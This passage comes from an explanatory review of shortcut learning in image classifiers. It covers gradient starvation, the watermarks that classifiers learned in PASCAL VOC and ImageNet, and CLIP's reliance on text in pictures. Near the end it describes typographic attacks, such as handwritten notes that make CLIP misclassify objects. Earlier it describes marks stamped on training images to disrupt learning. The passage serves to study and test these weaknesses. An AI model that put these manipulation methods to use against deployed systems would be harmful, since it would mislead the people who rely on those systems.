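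In the best-known experiment by Shah and colleagues, each picture has a handwritten digit on top and a CIFAR-10 photograph below. A zero always appears with a car and a one always appears with a truck. The digit is much like a text overlay, except that it occupies its own half of the picture. Four standard convolutional networks learned to classify these pictures perfectly. When the researchers randomly swapped the photographs between pictures, the networks' outputs hardly changed. When they swapped the digits instead, the outputs became unrelated to the labels, even though the photographs alone would have been enough for 95.4% accuracy.

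The networks ignored complex cues even when this lowered their accuracy on data like their training data. Shah and colleagues combined one simple cue that could give at most 95% accuracy with dozens of seven-band cues that could each give 100%. Fully connected networks scored about 95% and fell to chance when the simple cue was shuffled. The same networks reached 100% when the simple cue was left out of the data. The log-odds account can't explain this, because the ideal rule would have given all the weight to the perfect cues. The max-margin account also fits poorly, because a boundary that used every cue would have been much further from the data.

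It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that demonstrations of simplicity bias use semi-synthetic data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They give one and show that the bias occurs in networks with a single hidden layer. It still seems a stretch to assign a number of straight pieces to a feature such as "horse".

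Gradient starvation could produce this neglect. With two labels, the strength of a picture's pull on its own score equals the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. That probability is 0.5 at the start and 0.01 once the classifier is 99% sure of the right label. So if a colour cast gets a picture to 99%, the picture's contribution to learning the animal shrinks fiftyfold, even though the network has learned nothing about the animal yet.

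*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation". The experimenters brightened every dog picture, darkened every cat picture, and trained an ordinary network on them. It classified 100% of the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than chance, even though the cats and dogs were fully visible in all of them. The paper also derives how a frequent cue limits the learning of a rare one. Suppose one cue is in every picture of a class, another is in 10% of them, and neither occurs in other classes. By the time the classifier gives 99.99% confidence to a picture with only the common cue, it gives at most 72% to a picture with only the rare one.

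Taken literally, this result implies that a classifier would not rely on the horse tags, because every horse picture shows a horse and only a fifth have a tag. The result applies more naturally to artefacts that appear throughout a class, such as a colour cast or a compression trace. It fits the tags only if "horse" is a collection of many visual details (manes, legs, saddles, coats in different lights), each rarer than the tag. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* makes a similar argument about whiskers and the edges of the animals, which appear in the pictures much less often than the altered brightness.

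*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled, although the proof covers only very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. It also proposes penalising large outputs so that a network can't become extremely confident because of one feature. This raised accuracy on Colored MNIST with reversed colours from 23.7% to 68.4%.

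The penalised network still used colour. On test pictures that kept the reversed colour but not the digit, both versions scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour rule. The penalised network had also learned the shapes well enough to follow them when both cues were present. This is good evidence that a network can learn an artefact without neglecting the object. It is weaker evidence that starvation was the original problem, because a classifier that had learned both cues perfectly would still follow the colour in Colored MNIST. The penalised network's training accuracy was 70.0%, well below the 85% achievable from colour, and the experimenters had tuned the penalty using the reversed test set. The brightened dogs are better evidence of starvation, since the animal was as good a cue as the brightness.

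### What makes text and tints easy to pick up

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties of a cue that these accounts tend to mix: predictivity, which is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They measure shortcut bias as a network's reliance on a cue minus that of a statistically optimal classifier, so reliance that the data justify doesn't count as bias.

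In one experiment, every picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each predicted the label imperfectly. When both colours were right 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 relied more on the shape that covered more pixels. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if the circle's colour was the less reliable predictor. In a version that used lists of numbers instead of pictures, deeper networks had a stronger bias.

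Linear models showed little bias in these tests, which seems to contradict the max-margin derivation, in which the larger cue won. The reason is probably that the derivation used separable training data, while Hermann and colleagues used noisy cues, so no boundary could separate the two classes completely. This matches the log-odds case, where size cancels. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units brought the bias back even with noisy cues, and Hermann and colleagues derive the bias mathematically for such networks.

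The two properties are not fully independent either. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) relates shortcuts to the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how a wide network learns, in which the leading patterns (the top eigenfunctions) are learned fastest. It found that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label rises. If a photographer tagged more horse pictures, the tag would therefore become a better cue, and the network would also learn it faster. The paper reports that Waterbirds complicated the measurements, because the landbirds' large majority in the dataset acted as a shortcut of its own, and the availability measure can't detect a shortcut that the network learns later than another one.

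None of these experiments shows directly why real tags and colour casts are easy for a classifier to pick up, but the way a convolutional network works suggests an answer. A uniform tint shifts the same colour channel in the same direction at every pixel. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, these 50,176 small shifts add up, while random noise in the pixels largely cancels. A first-layer filter that compares red with blue, followed by averaging, is enough to detect the tint. However, a faint tint could get lost among ordinary differences in average colour, such as those between a beach and a forest.

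A printed logo has the same strokes every time, so one or a few filters can match parts of it wherever it appears. A horse's outline changes as it moves and its colour changes with the light, so a detector has to combine many partial patterns over several layers. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Hermann and colleagues, that when two features were equally predictive, networks typically relied more on the one that a linear classifier could read out more easily before the network was trained. Applying that finding to watermarks is still an inference, because the experiments in this section recorded the networks' outputs and which regions influenced them, but not which layer first detected the artefact.

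### How many marked pictures suffice?

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, varied the share of zebra pictures that carried a watermark. They took pictures of horses and zebras from ImageNet and put the watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures, varying its text but not its colour or size. They trained one convolutional network for each share and tested it on clean and watermarked versions of the same test pictures. They also used attribution maps, which show how much each region contributed to a prediction, to rank the watermark against parts of the animal such as the eyes and the mane.

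The watermark's influence was clear in the attribution maps once 15% of the zebras were marked, but accuracy was a much weaker early sign of it. At 25%, the watermark already had an average rank of about 2.3 among the regions, but accuracy on the two test sets differed by only 3.6%. As more zebras were marked, the rank levelled off at around 1.5, while the accuracy gap grew to 50%. By then the network classified every picture with a watermark as a zebra and every picture without one as a horse.

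The log-odds help to explain why the damage comes so late as the dose increases. A watermark is conclusive evidence of a zebra at every dose, because no horse in the training set has one, but a missing watermark becomes stronger evidence of a horse with the dose. If a share $s$ of the zebras carries the mark and the classes are equally large, the odds that an unmarked picture shows a zebra are $1 - s$ to 1.

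| Share of zebras marked | Chance that an unmarked picture shows a zebra | Vote of a missing mark |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 46% | −0.16 |
| 25% | 43% | −0.29 |
| 50% | 33% | −0.69 |
| 90% | 9% | −2.30 |
| 100% | 0% | unbounded |

When 25% of the zebra pictures carry a watermark, its absence is almost no evidence against "zebra", and the network has to learn stripes to recognise the other three quarters. At 90%, its absence is strong evidence against "zebra", and few pictures require the stripes. Hinns and Martens likewise attribute the modest early effect to the unmarked pictures. The eyes still ranked high in many of their networks, so marking only some of the pictures did not make the networks ignore the object completely, as Shah and colleagues saw when the digit was in every picture.

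About 20% of the horse images in PASCAL VOC carry a tag. In the zebra experiment, watermarks on a similar share of a class clearly influenced the classifier, with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison is loose, because Hinns and Martens used two classes and one style of watermark, and the classifier that relied on the horse tags was of an older type.

A network can learn an artefact even when far fewer training pictures contain it. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks trained on data with a spurious pattern in only a few pictures of one class. The experimenters scored how strongly the trained network linked the pattern to that class. A single marked picture among 60,000 could raise the score significantly above that of a network trained without it. Memorisation would explain this, since a network that fits every training picture can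 use the pattern to fit the one picture that contains it. Because nearly all pictures lack so rare an artefact, its absence doesn't help the network tell classes apart, so its main effect should be on the occasional new picture that contains it.

At the other extreme, every training picture carries a mark that gives away its class. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* proposes stamping pictures with handwritten class numbers. When a ResNet-18 trained on pictures with half-transparent digits was tested on unmarked ones, its best accuracy fell from over 70% to under 40% on CIFAR-10 and from over 50% to under 30% on ImageNet. The handwriting differed from picture to picture, so a text overlay can work as a shortcut without being identical each time.

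The same researchers also tried marks that people would hardly notice. When they set an average of 22 of the 3,072 values in each CIFAR-10 picture to full brightness, in a fixed pattern for each class, accuracy stayed at 40% or less. A pattern of overlapping squares that brightened or darkened the picture by 10% also pushed accuracy below 40%, but strong augmentation of the training pictures undid this. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reduces the mark to a single pixel.

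These results show that a cue's size cannot fully explain why a network learns it. Twenty-two numbers make up 0.7% of the picture, and the object usually covers far more. But the bright dots, unlike the object, are identical in every picture of the class, so a network can detect them with one fixed set of weights. A small tag that never changes may have its effect for the same reason. The networks that reached nearly 40% accuracy on unmarked CIFAR-10 pictures had also learned something about the objects, since guessing would give only 10%.

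## Which text overlays have classifiers trained on labelled photographs relied on?

Researchers deliberately added the watermarks to the zebra photographs and the class numbers to the aeroplane photographs. Classifiers have also relied on text that was already in the photographs and that the dataset makers had overlooked. The best-known examples are a source tag in horse photographs, a Chinese watermark in carton photographs and a stock agency's logo in photographs of green apples.

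### The horse tag in PASCAL VOC 2007

About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007 have a source tag at the bottom, often in the left corner. The classifier that relied on this tag converted each photograph to greyscale and described many small patches by their edges. For each of eight areas (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters), it summarised these descriptions in a Fisher vector, a list of numbers recording how the patches differ from typical ones. For each of the 20 classes, a linear classifier then used a weighted sum of these numbers, with learned weights, to predict whether the object was present.

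When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph and left the rest unchanged, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. They also placed a sports car on a meadow. The classifier correctly found no horse in this picture, but when they added the tag, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Horses are often found in meadows, so the test also shows that the setting alone was not enough for the classifier to answer "horse".

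These tests show that the tag could decide the classification of individual pictures. Attribution maps are evidence that the Fisher vector classifier generally relied on it. Averaged over the horse class, that classifier's map was strongest along the bottom and in the bottom left corner, where the tags are, while the deep network's map was strongest around the centre.

People often retell the horse watermark case as a failure of deep learning, or don't say what kind of classifier it was. Hinns and Martens, for example, open with the success of deep learning and then mention the watermarks as a shortcut that "models" learned. The deep network in the study did not rely on the horse watermark, though it did use the blue padding around aeroplanes as a shortcut.

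This comparison doesn't show that deep networks are immune to such tags, because the two models also differed considerably in their training data and image size. The deep network had first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection whose classes include "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), so it had already learned what horses look like. Its further training used the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC instead of the 2007 one, and may have included fewer tags. It also received pictures shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side, compared with up to 480 for the other model, which would have made a small line of text harder to detect.

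Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the earlier training on ImageNet and to the way the Fisher vector classifier divides the picture. Each area has its own set of numbers, so the linear classifier can give a large weight to letter-like edges at the bottom and none to similar edges elsewhere. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't vary these factors one at a time.

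### The Chinese watermark on cartons

Deep networks have learned a watermark in ImageNet, Chinese text that names carton factories or their contacts. The text appears on many training pictures of cartons but on none in the validation set. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* notes that it is generally at the centre of the picture, so the usual cropping doesn't remove it. The paper credits earlier work with discovering that VGG16, a convolutional network, used this text to recognise cartons.

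Li and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-W to measure the effect on other networks. They wrote 捷径, the Chinese word for "shortcut", three times in a row across the middle of every picture in ImageNet's validation set. The characters are thin, white and half transparent. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each of the six characters takes up 36 pixels, so the text runs nearly from edge to edge.

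The test has two main measures. The ImageNet-W gap is the change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes when the text is added, and the carton gap is the change on carton pictures alone. The carton gap is needed because any text can lower accuracy by hiding part of the object. If that were the only effect, accuracy on cartons would fall too. If a network uses the text as evidence for "carton", its accuracy should rise on cartons and fall on other classes.

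ResNet-50 relied on a text overlay as a sign that an image showed a carton. When the text was added to images, the model's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%. It labelled pictures of a hen, an ostrich and a tiger shark as cartons. Across the models in the main comparison, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points, and accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7 points.

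The table shows some of the results. The last column is the average rise, over all pictures, in the probability that the model assigns to "carton". This probability starts at just under 0.1% for every model.

| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy without text | Change with text | Change on cartons | Rise in probability of "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
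| RegNet-32gf, a larger convolutional network | ImageNet | 80.8% | −14.1 | +32 | +3.74 |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 | +1.20 |
| ViT-L/16, a larger one | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| ViT-H/14, trained first to fill in hidden patches | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 | +0.43 |
| ViT-H/14, trained first on Instagram | 3.6 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 | +0.35 |
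| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on captions | Web pictures | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |

The average depends a lot on which models are included. Seven of the 19 models in the main comparison are ResNet-50s trained in different ways, and they lost 19 points on average, while the other twelve lost about 6. The overall losses range from 3.1 to 26.7 points, and the gains on cartons range from 8 to 52.

The transformers trained on ImageNet alone lost far less accuracy overall than ResNet-50, yet their accuracy on cartons rose nearly as much. They had learned to associate the text with cartons, but this association rarely outweighed a clearly visible object such as an ostrich. In a carton picture, the text and the object both favour "carton", so even a weak association can turn a near miss into a correct answer. The transformers lost less accuracy than convolutional networks trained on the same pictures,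 so these results don't support the suspicion that attention makes transformers more prone to shortcuts.

The carton shortcut can hardly explain the overall loss of 4.4 points for CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match web pictures with their captions. The average probability of "carton" rose by only a hundredth of a point. CLIP's accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points, but that is only six pictures, because ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class.

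Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer collection of test pictures for the same classes. ResNet-50 lost 26.1 points, almost the same as before. The collection has only ten pictures of cartons, and ResNet-50 got seven more of them right with the text than without. The CLIP model in the table got no more cartons right with the text, though it gave them a slightly higher probability.

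### Presence, wording and shape

The characters for "shortcut" have nothing to do with cartons, and Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters rather than its content. The training pictures help to explain why. The names of factories and salespeople varied, so a network had no fixed phrase to learn, but the pictures shared a row of dense Chinese characters across the middle.

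To check this, the researchers tried other texts on ResNet-50:

| Text | Script | Change in accuracy | Change on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shortcut", three times | Chinese | −26.6 | +40 |
| "one two three four five six" | Chinese | −6.1 | +22 |
| "shortcut", twice | Korean | −12.3 | +34 |
| "shortcut" | Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |
| "shortcut" | Latin | −6.4 | +8 |
| The first twelve letters of the alphabet | Latin | −5.5 | +4 |
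| "shortcut" | Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |

The effect therefore depends on what the text looks like as well as whether it is present. All the texts lowered overall accuracy, but with the Latin alphabet or the Arabic word added, the classifier recognised only two more cartons out of 50. With the Korean text it recognised 17 more, though it had never learned to read and so couldn't have used the text's meaning. The gain was smaller with Chinese numerals, which Li and colleagues suspect is because their shapes are simpler. Some have only one to three strokes. They also report stronger reliance when the text looks more like the watermarks on the training cartons. The cue seems to be the visual texture of complex characters, which different words can share.

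The table also gives a rough idea of how much of ResNet-50's loss came from the text covering parts of the objects. The model lost between 5.5 and 7.8 points with the Latin and Arabic texts, which hardly increased its carton predictions. If the Chinese text covered the objects about as much, most of the 26.6-point loss it caused came from the model's response to Chinese characters. This is only an estimate, because the strokes of each text cover a different amount of the picture, and the Japanese text caused the smallest loss of all.

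### Other classes that respond to Chinese text

Some of that loss may have gone to classes other than "carton". Bykov and colleagues tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, including ResNets, VGG networks and two transformers. They made four sets of copies of 998 ImageNet pictures, adding seven random characters in a random place on each copy. One set used Chinese characters, one Latin letters, one Hindi characters and one numerals. For every class, they used AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) to measure how well the network's score for that class separated the marked pictures from the unmarked ones.

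The Chinese characters gave much higher values than the other three scripts. The classes that responded most to the other scripts, such as "web site" and "book jacket", are associated with writing, so letters are a reasonable clue for a network to use. The classes that responded to Chinese, such as "broom" and "safe", have no obvious connection with writing, which suggests that the response came from particular training pictures rather than a general reaction to text.

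Because the characters were random, no word or name could have caused the effect. Their position was random too, so the networks didn't need the text to run across the centre as it does on the cartons.

In GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to the Chinese text. AUROC measures how consistently a score changes and ignores the size of the change, so a class can have a high AUROC even if its score rises too little to affect the answer. The text therefore may not be able to change the network's answer to every one of those 285 classes. The scores of some classes reliably fell when Chinese characters appeared, so the absence of the watermark counted in their favour. The other scripts didn't have this effect to the same degree.

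A network can also keep this response after the labels that produced it are replaced. Developers often keep the features of an ImageNet network and train only a new final layer for their own task. Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet-161, another convolutional network, and Caltech-256, a collection with its own 256 classes. Some of the new class scores also distinguished pictures with Chinese characters from those without, because the new layer used existing units that responded to the characters. A developer's network could therefore be sensitive to the characters even if the developer never used a picture of a carton.

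### A stock agency's logo on Granny Smith apples

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) came across a watermark while looking for something else in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*. Their program changes a picture slightly to make a network as confident as possible in another class, and the changes are meant to show what the network associates with that class. They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because with ordinary networks the program's changes tend to look like meaningless noise.

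When the target was "granny smith", the program kept drawing shapes that looked like text. In one example, it changed a photograph of a bell pepper until the network classified it as a Granny Smith with 94% confidence, and lettering appeared in the picture. The researchers then looked through the 1,300 training pictures of the apple and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from iStockphoto, a stock photo agency. Watermarks occur in other ImageNet classes too, but this seemed to be the only one with so many of a single kind. Pasting an imitation of the iStockphoto mark onto the bell pepper made the network classify it as "granny smith" with 65% confidence.

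Researchers added the same mark to all the test pictures and ran three networks on them. The main measure was precision, the share of a network's "granny smith" answers that are correct.

| Network | Overall accuracy | Precision for "granny smith" | Share of Granny Smiths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
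| EfficientNet-B7, trained with extra pictures | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

These percentages fit a test with 30 Granny Smith pictures. If so, the ordinary ResNet-50 wrongly answered "granny smith" 3 times without the watermark and 22 times with it. For EfficientNet-B7, the number rose from 3 to 13. The watermark looks nothing like an apple, so the sevenfold increase in ResNet-50's errors is good evidence that the network had linked the watermark to the "granny smith" label.

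In absolute terms, though, the iStockphoto watermark produced few false Granny Smiths. If the other classes also had 30 test pictures each, it caused the ordinary ResNet-50 to make about 4,100 more errors, of which only about 19 were false Granny Smiths. Boreiko and colleagues explain that the mark contains lines like those of a bow, a safety pin or a reel, which also reduces accuracy. The Chinese watermark was a much stronger cue for its class, possibly because a much larger share of the carton pictures carried it. The iStockphoto mark was on only 4% of the apple pictures.

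EfficientNet-B7 had also trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million pictures. Boreiko and colleagues take the network's false alarms as a sign that JFT-300M contains the same watermarks. That is possible, but the network had trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures too, and could have learned the association from those alone.

### Graffiti and printed labels

Writing can also be part of the photographed scene. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all of ImageNet for features that could make a classifier predict a class when the object was absent. They split each class score of a robust ResNet-50 into components and found the training pictures that activated each component most. Two people then judged whether each component represented the object or something else. Both agreed on 322 spurious features in 230 classes. Most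 of those the paper describes are objects or surroundings, such as bird feeders for "hummingbird", but at least two involve writing.

Classifiers have relied on graffiti to recognise freight cars and on printed labels to recognise hard discs. Graffiti often covers the freight cars in ImageNet. To test whether graffiti alone was enough for networks to predict "freight car", researchers searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for pictures with graffiti but no freight car. They found 179 that four different networks all classified as "freight car". They also found pictures of labels without a hard disc that all four networks classified as "hard disc".

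Unlike the watermarks, these cues are part of the scene, and a person might use them too. A metal box with a technical label could well be a hard disc. The cues become harmful when the writing alone is enough for a classifier to answer "hard disc" or "freight car" for an image that contains neither. Cropping out a corner or asking photographers for clean originals would not remove the writing, because it is on the object itself.

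Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of the spurious features into a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each that show the feature without the object. The score is again an AUROC, which here measures how well a network's confidence in the class separates real examples from these photographs. A network that isn't misled would score 1.

The robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, a later convolutional network, scored 0.803 after training on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes and 0.910 when it was trained first on the full ImageNet, which has about 21,000 classes. A likely reason for the improvement is that some of the misleading features, including bird feeders, are separate classes in the full ImageNet, so the network has to learn to tell them apart from the birds.

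These scores are limited evidence about text because they average over 100 features, most of which have no writing in them. The researchers also included a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks had misclassified it. The robust ResNet-50 was one of the four, so its low score is partly a result of how they selected the pictures. This matters less for networks outside those four, and even the best of those trained on the 1,000 classes alone scored well below 1. VOLO-D5, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on the ordinary test images, scored 0.882.

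### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The networks in these studies date from 2023 or earlier, and many are much older. The results show what image classifiers learned from PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, but they may not hold for newer models, which may have trained on different pictures in a different way. More recent work has mostly changed the text, planted a new watermark or used the test for another purpose, rather than repeating the carton test on newer models.

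*MiMu* (2025) tests transformers with kinds of marks common on the web. One test set has words such as "Copyright", "License" and "Private" written over ImageNet pictures in various styles. Another puts web addresses on pictures from 200 ImageNet classes. The transformers train on ordinary photographs, so the tests check for associations that nobody deliberately added to the training data, as ImageNet-W does for the Chinese text.

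*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes a network tested on clean pictures and on copies with a watermark. The watermark consistently pushed the prediction towards the class "rook". This is the same pattern as in the car classified as a horse, but in a deep network and over a whole test set.

In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) adapted ImageNet-W to test whether they could remove an added feature, such as a watermark, from an encoder's output. They kept three encoders fixed (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) and trained a small classifier on the output of each, then looked for the direction in the output that corresponds to the feature and removed it. Ideally, the classifier should then do as well as it does on the same picture without the feature.

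The benchmark therefore compares ways of removing a feature, and its main results don't show how strongly each encoder links a watermark to cartons. Although the study is from 2026, its encoders date from 2021 to 2023, so it doesn't show whether the newest models have the carton shortcut.

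## Why do models trained on captions respond to words in a picture?

The ImageNet networks that linked Chinese characters to cartons responded to how the characters looked. Models trained on captions can also respond to what a word means, so they may mistake an object for the thing named on a note beside it. The best-known of these models is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web pictures and their captions.

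### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list with the same number of entries. The training program scales each list so that its squared entries sum to 1, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum $s_{ij}$ measures how similar picture $i$ is to caption $j$ and reaches 1 when the two scaled lists are identical.

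For a batch of $N$ pairs, the program computes the similarity of every picture to every caption. It then changes the parameters of both networks to lower the loss

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for picking each picture's own caption out of the $N$ captions, and the second is the loss for picking each caption's own picture. The number $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity affects the loss. Training raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of false pairs, hence the name "contrastive training".

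The trained model can classify pictures without labelled examples. The user writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi", and the text encoder turns each caption into numbers. The model outputs the label whose caption has the numbers most similar to the picture's.

Reading the text in a picture helps more with caption matching than with ordinary classification. In a hypothetical batch of 4,096 picture-caption pairs, 40 captions mention a dog. A model that gives every caption equal probability has a loss of log 4,096, or 8.3, per picture. If it can recognise dogs, it can narrow a dog picture to those 40 captions, which reduces the loss to 3.7. If the picture also shows a kennel's name and only one caption contains that name, the loss can fall almost to zero. An ImageNet classifier only has to identify the breed, but caption matching also rewards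 anything that distinguishes one picture of a breed from another, which printed names and titles do very well.

The matching task may also explain why a model can treat a written word like the object it names. To match a poster that reads "tiger" with its caption, the image encoder has to produce numbers similar to those the text encoder produces for the word. Captions for photographs of real tigers contain the same word, so the image encoder has to produce similar numbers for those photographs too, and it ends up representing the written word and the animal in similar ways.

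### How often captions repeat the text

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-recognition program on every picture in LAION-2B, the larger version of LAION, and compared the words it found with the captions. The program found text in 54.6% of the pictures. In 33.4% of all pictures, at least one word also appeared in the caption, though this probably includes some trivial overlaps, such as a shared "the". On average, 15.4% of a caption's words appeared in the picture, or 30.5% if near matches are counted to allow for misread letters.

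For *T-MARS* (2023), Maini, Goyal and colleagues sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand, which avoids this problem but gives a much smaller sample.

| What matches the caption | Text in the picture | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| What the picture shows | None | 46.7% |
| What the picture shows | Unrelated, such as a website's name | 9.8% |
| Both what it shows and its text | Matches the caption | 19.1% |
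| Only its text, as on many book covers | Matches the caption | 20.7% |
| Nothing | Not specified | 3.7% |

For a fifth of the pairs, then, a model could match the picture to its caption only by reading the text in the picture. Maini and colleagues expect a model to ignore unrelated text, such as a website's name, because it doesn't help with the matching. A watermark should therefore matter less to CLIP than a title, unless captions often name the website or agency.

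CLIP itself probably increased the overlap between captions and the text in LAION's pictures. LAION's makers discarded image-caption pairs with a CLIP similarity below about 0.28. Lin and colleagues found that LAION pictures with text had an average similarity of 0.336 to their captions. Painting over the text lowered this to 0.297, while painting over areas where other pictures had text lowered it only to 0.326. The filter must therefore have kept some pairs mainly because the picture contained words from the caption. In Conceptual 12M, a web collection filtered by rules instead of CLIP scores, only 6.2% of caption words appeared in the pictures.

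### What training on repeated captions does

Lin and colleagues tested how text in pictures affects training by training CLIP models from scratch on different subsets of LAION-2B. With a ResNet-50 image encoder and 12 million image-caption pairs, accuracy on ImageNet was 36.0% for a random subset, 40.9% for pictures without text and 12.9% for pictures that all had text.

Text in the pictures did little harm unless the captions repeated it. In further runs with 3 million pairs each, every picture contained text. When none of the text appeared in the caption, accuracy was 19.3%, close to the 20.4% for the same number of randomly selected pairs. When the picture contained every word of the caption, accuracy fell to 1.2%. Models trained on these pairs had learned to match printed words with captions but hardly anything about objects. The researchers note that captions with a high overlap with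 the picture's text are shorter on average, so the repetition may not account for the whole drop.

Maini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding artificial image-caption pairs to 180,000 ordinary ones. Pairs in which only the written text matched the caption lowered accuracy by 0.89 on their scale, about as much as mislabelled pairs did (0.80). Pairs that showed the right object with the caption written over it raised accuracy by 0.27, slightly more than the same pictures without writing (0.23).

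That last result is surprising if simple cues crowd out complex ones, because the model should have been able to rely on the written caption without learning the object. The 180,000 ordinary pairs may have prevented this, because the model still had to recognise objects to match them. The experiment measured accuracy on ordinary pictures of ten classes, so it doesn't show whether the same model would rely on the writing when it contradicted the object.

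### Encoders trained without labels

If reading is useful because it helps an encoder match pictures to captions, encoders trained on pictures alone should respond less to text. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with two such encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Both learn from a pretext task. The program crops and recolours the same picture in two ways, and the encoder has to give the two versions similar numbers.

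The researchers traced the similarity of two pictures back to pairs of regions. For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came partly from a text logo in the lower left corner of both, while SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' came from the trucks. They then trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output to distinguish eight ImageNet classes of truck and van, and tested it with and without a logo inserted into every picture.

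| Encoder | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without its most text-sensitive early features | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained on class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

The 4.5-point loss disappeared almost completely when the researchers removed the early-layer features that responded most to text. This is good evidence that CLIP's response to text caused the loss. The comparison between encoders is weaker evidence about captions, because CLIP was also trained on different pictures from the other encoders. The training runs by Lin and colleagues provide the missing evidence, because they changed the image-caption pairs and kept the training method the same.

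SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness. On fish photographs, they relied on the people holding the fish. When every test picture contained a person, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the random cropping used in training, because a person in the middle of the picture often appears in both crops and the model can match the crops using the person alone. They conclude that the training task largely determines which features an encoder exaggerates.

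A model's response to text can carry over to a classifier built on its output. PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used its output to train a COVID-19 classifier on chest X-rays from two collections, only one of which had positive cases. The classifier was right on every test image from the all-negative collection, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative images (40%) from the mixed one. PubMedCLIP's similarity scores for pairs of positive images came from text-like annotations on both images. The annotations could explain the false alarms, but so could other differences between the collections.

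### From the apple labelled "iPod" to sticky notes

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, according to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). The Decoder reports examples from the paper in which CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod, and a dog with the word "pizza" in the picture as a pizza. The text didn't have to spell out the label, since CLIP also classified a poodle as a piggy bank when dollar signs were added to the photograph. Researchers call such misleading text a typographic attack.

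To measure how common the error is, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. In a second version, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note, leaving the object and the paper in view. Each model had to choose between the object and the word on the note.

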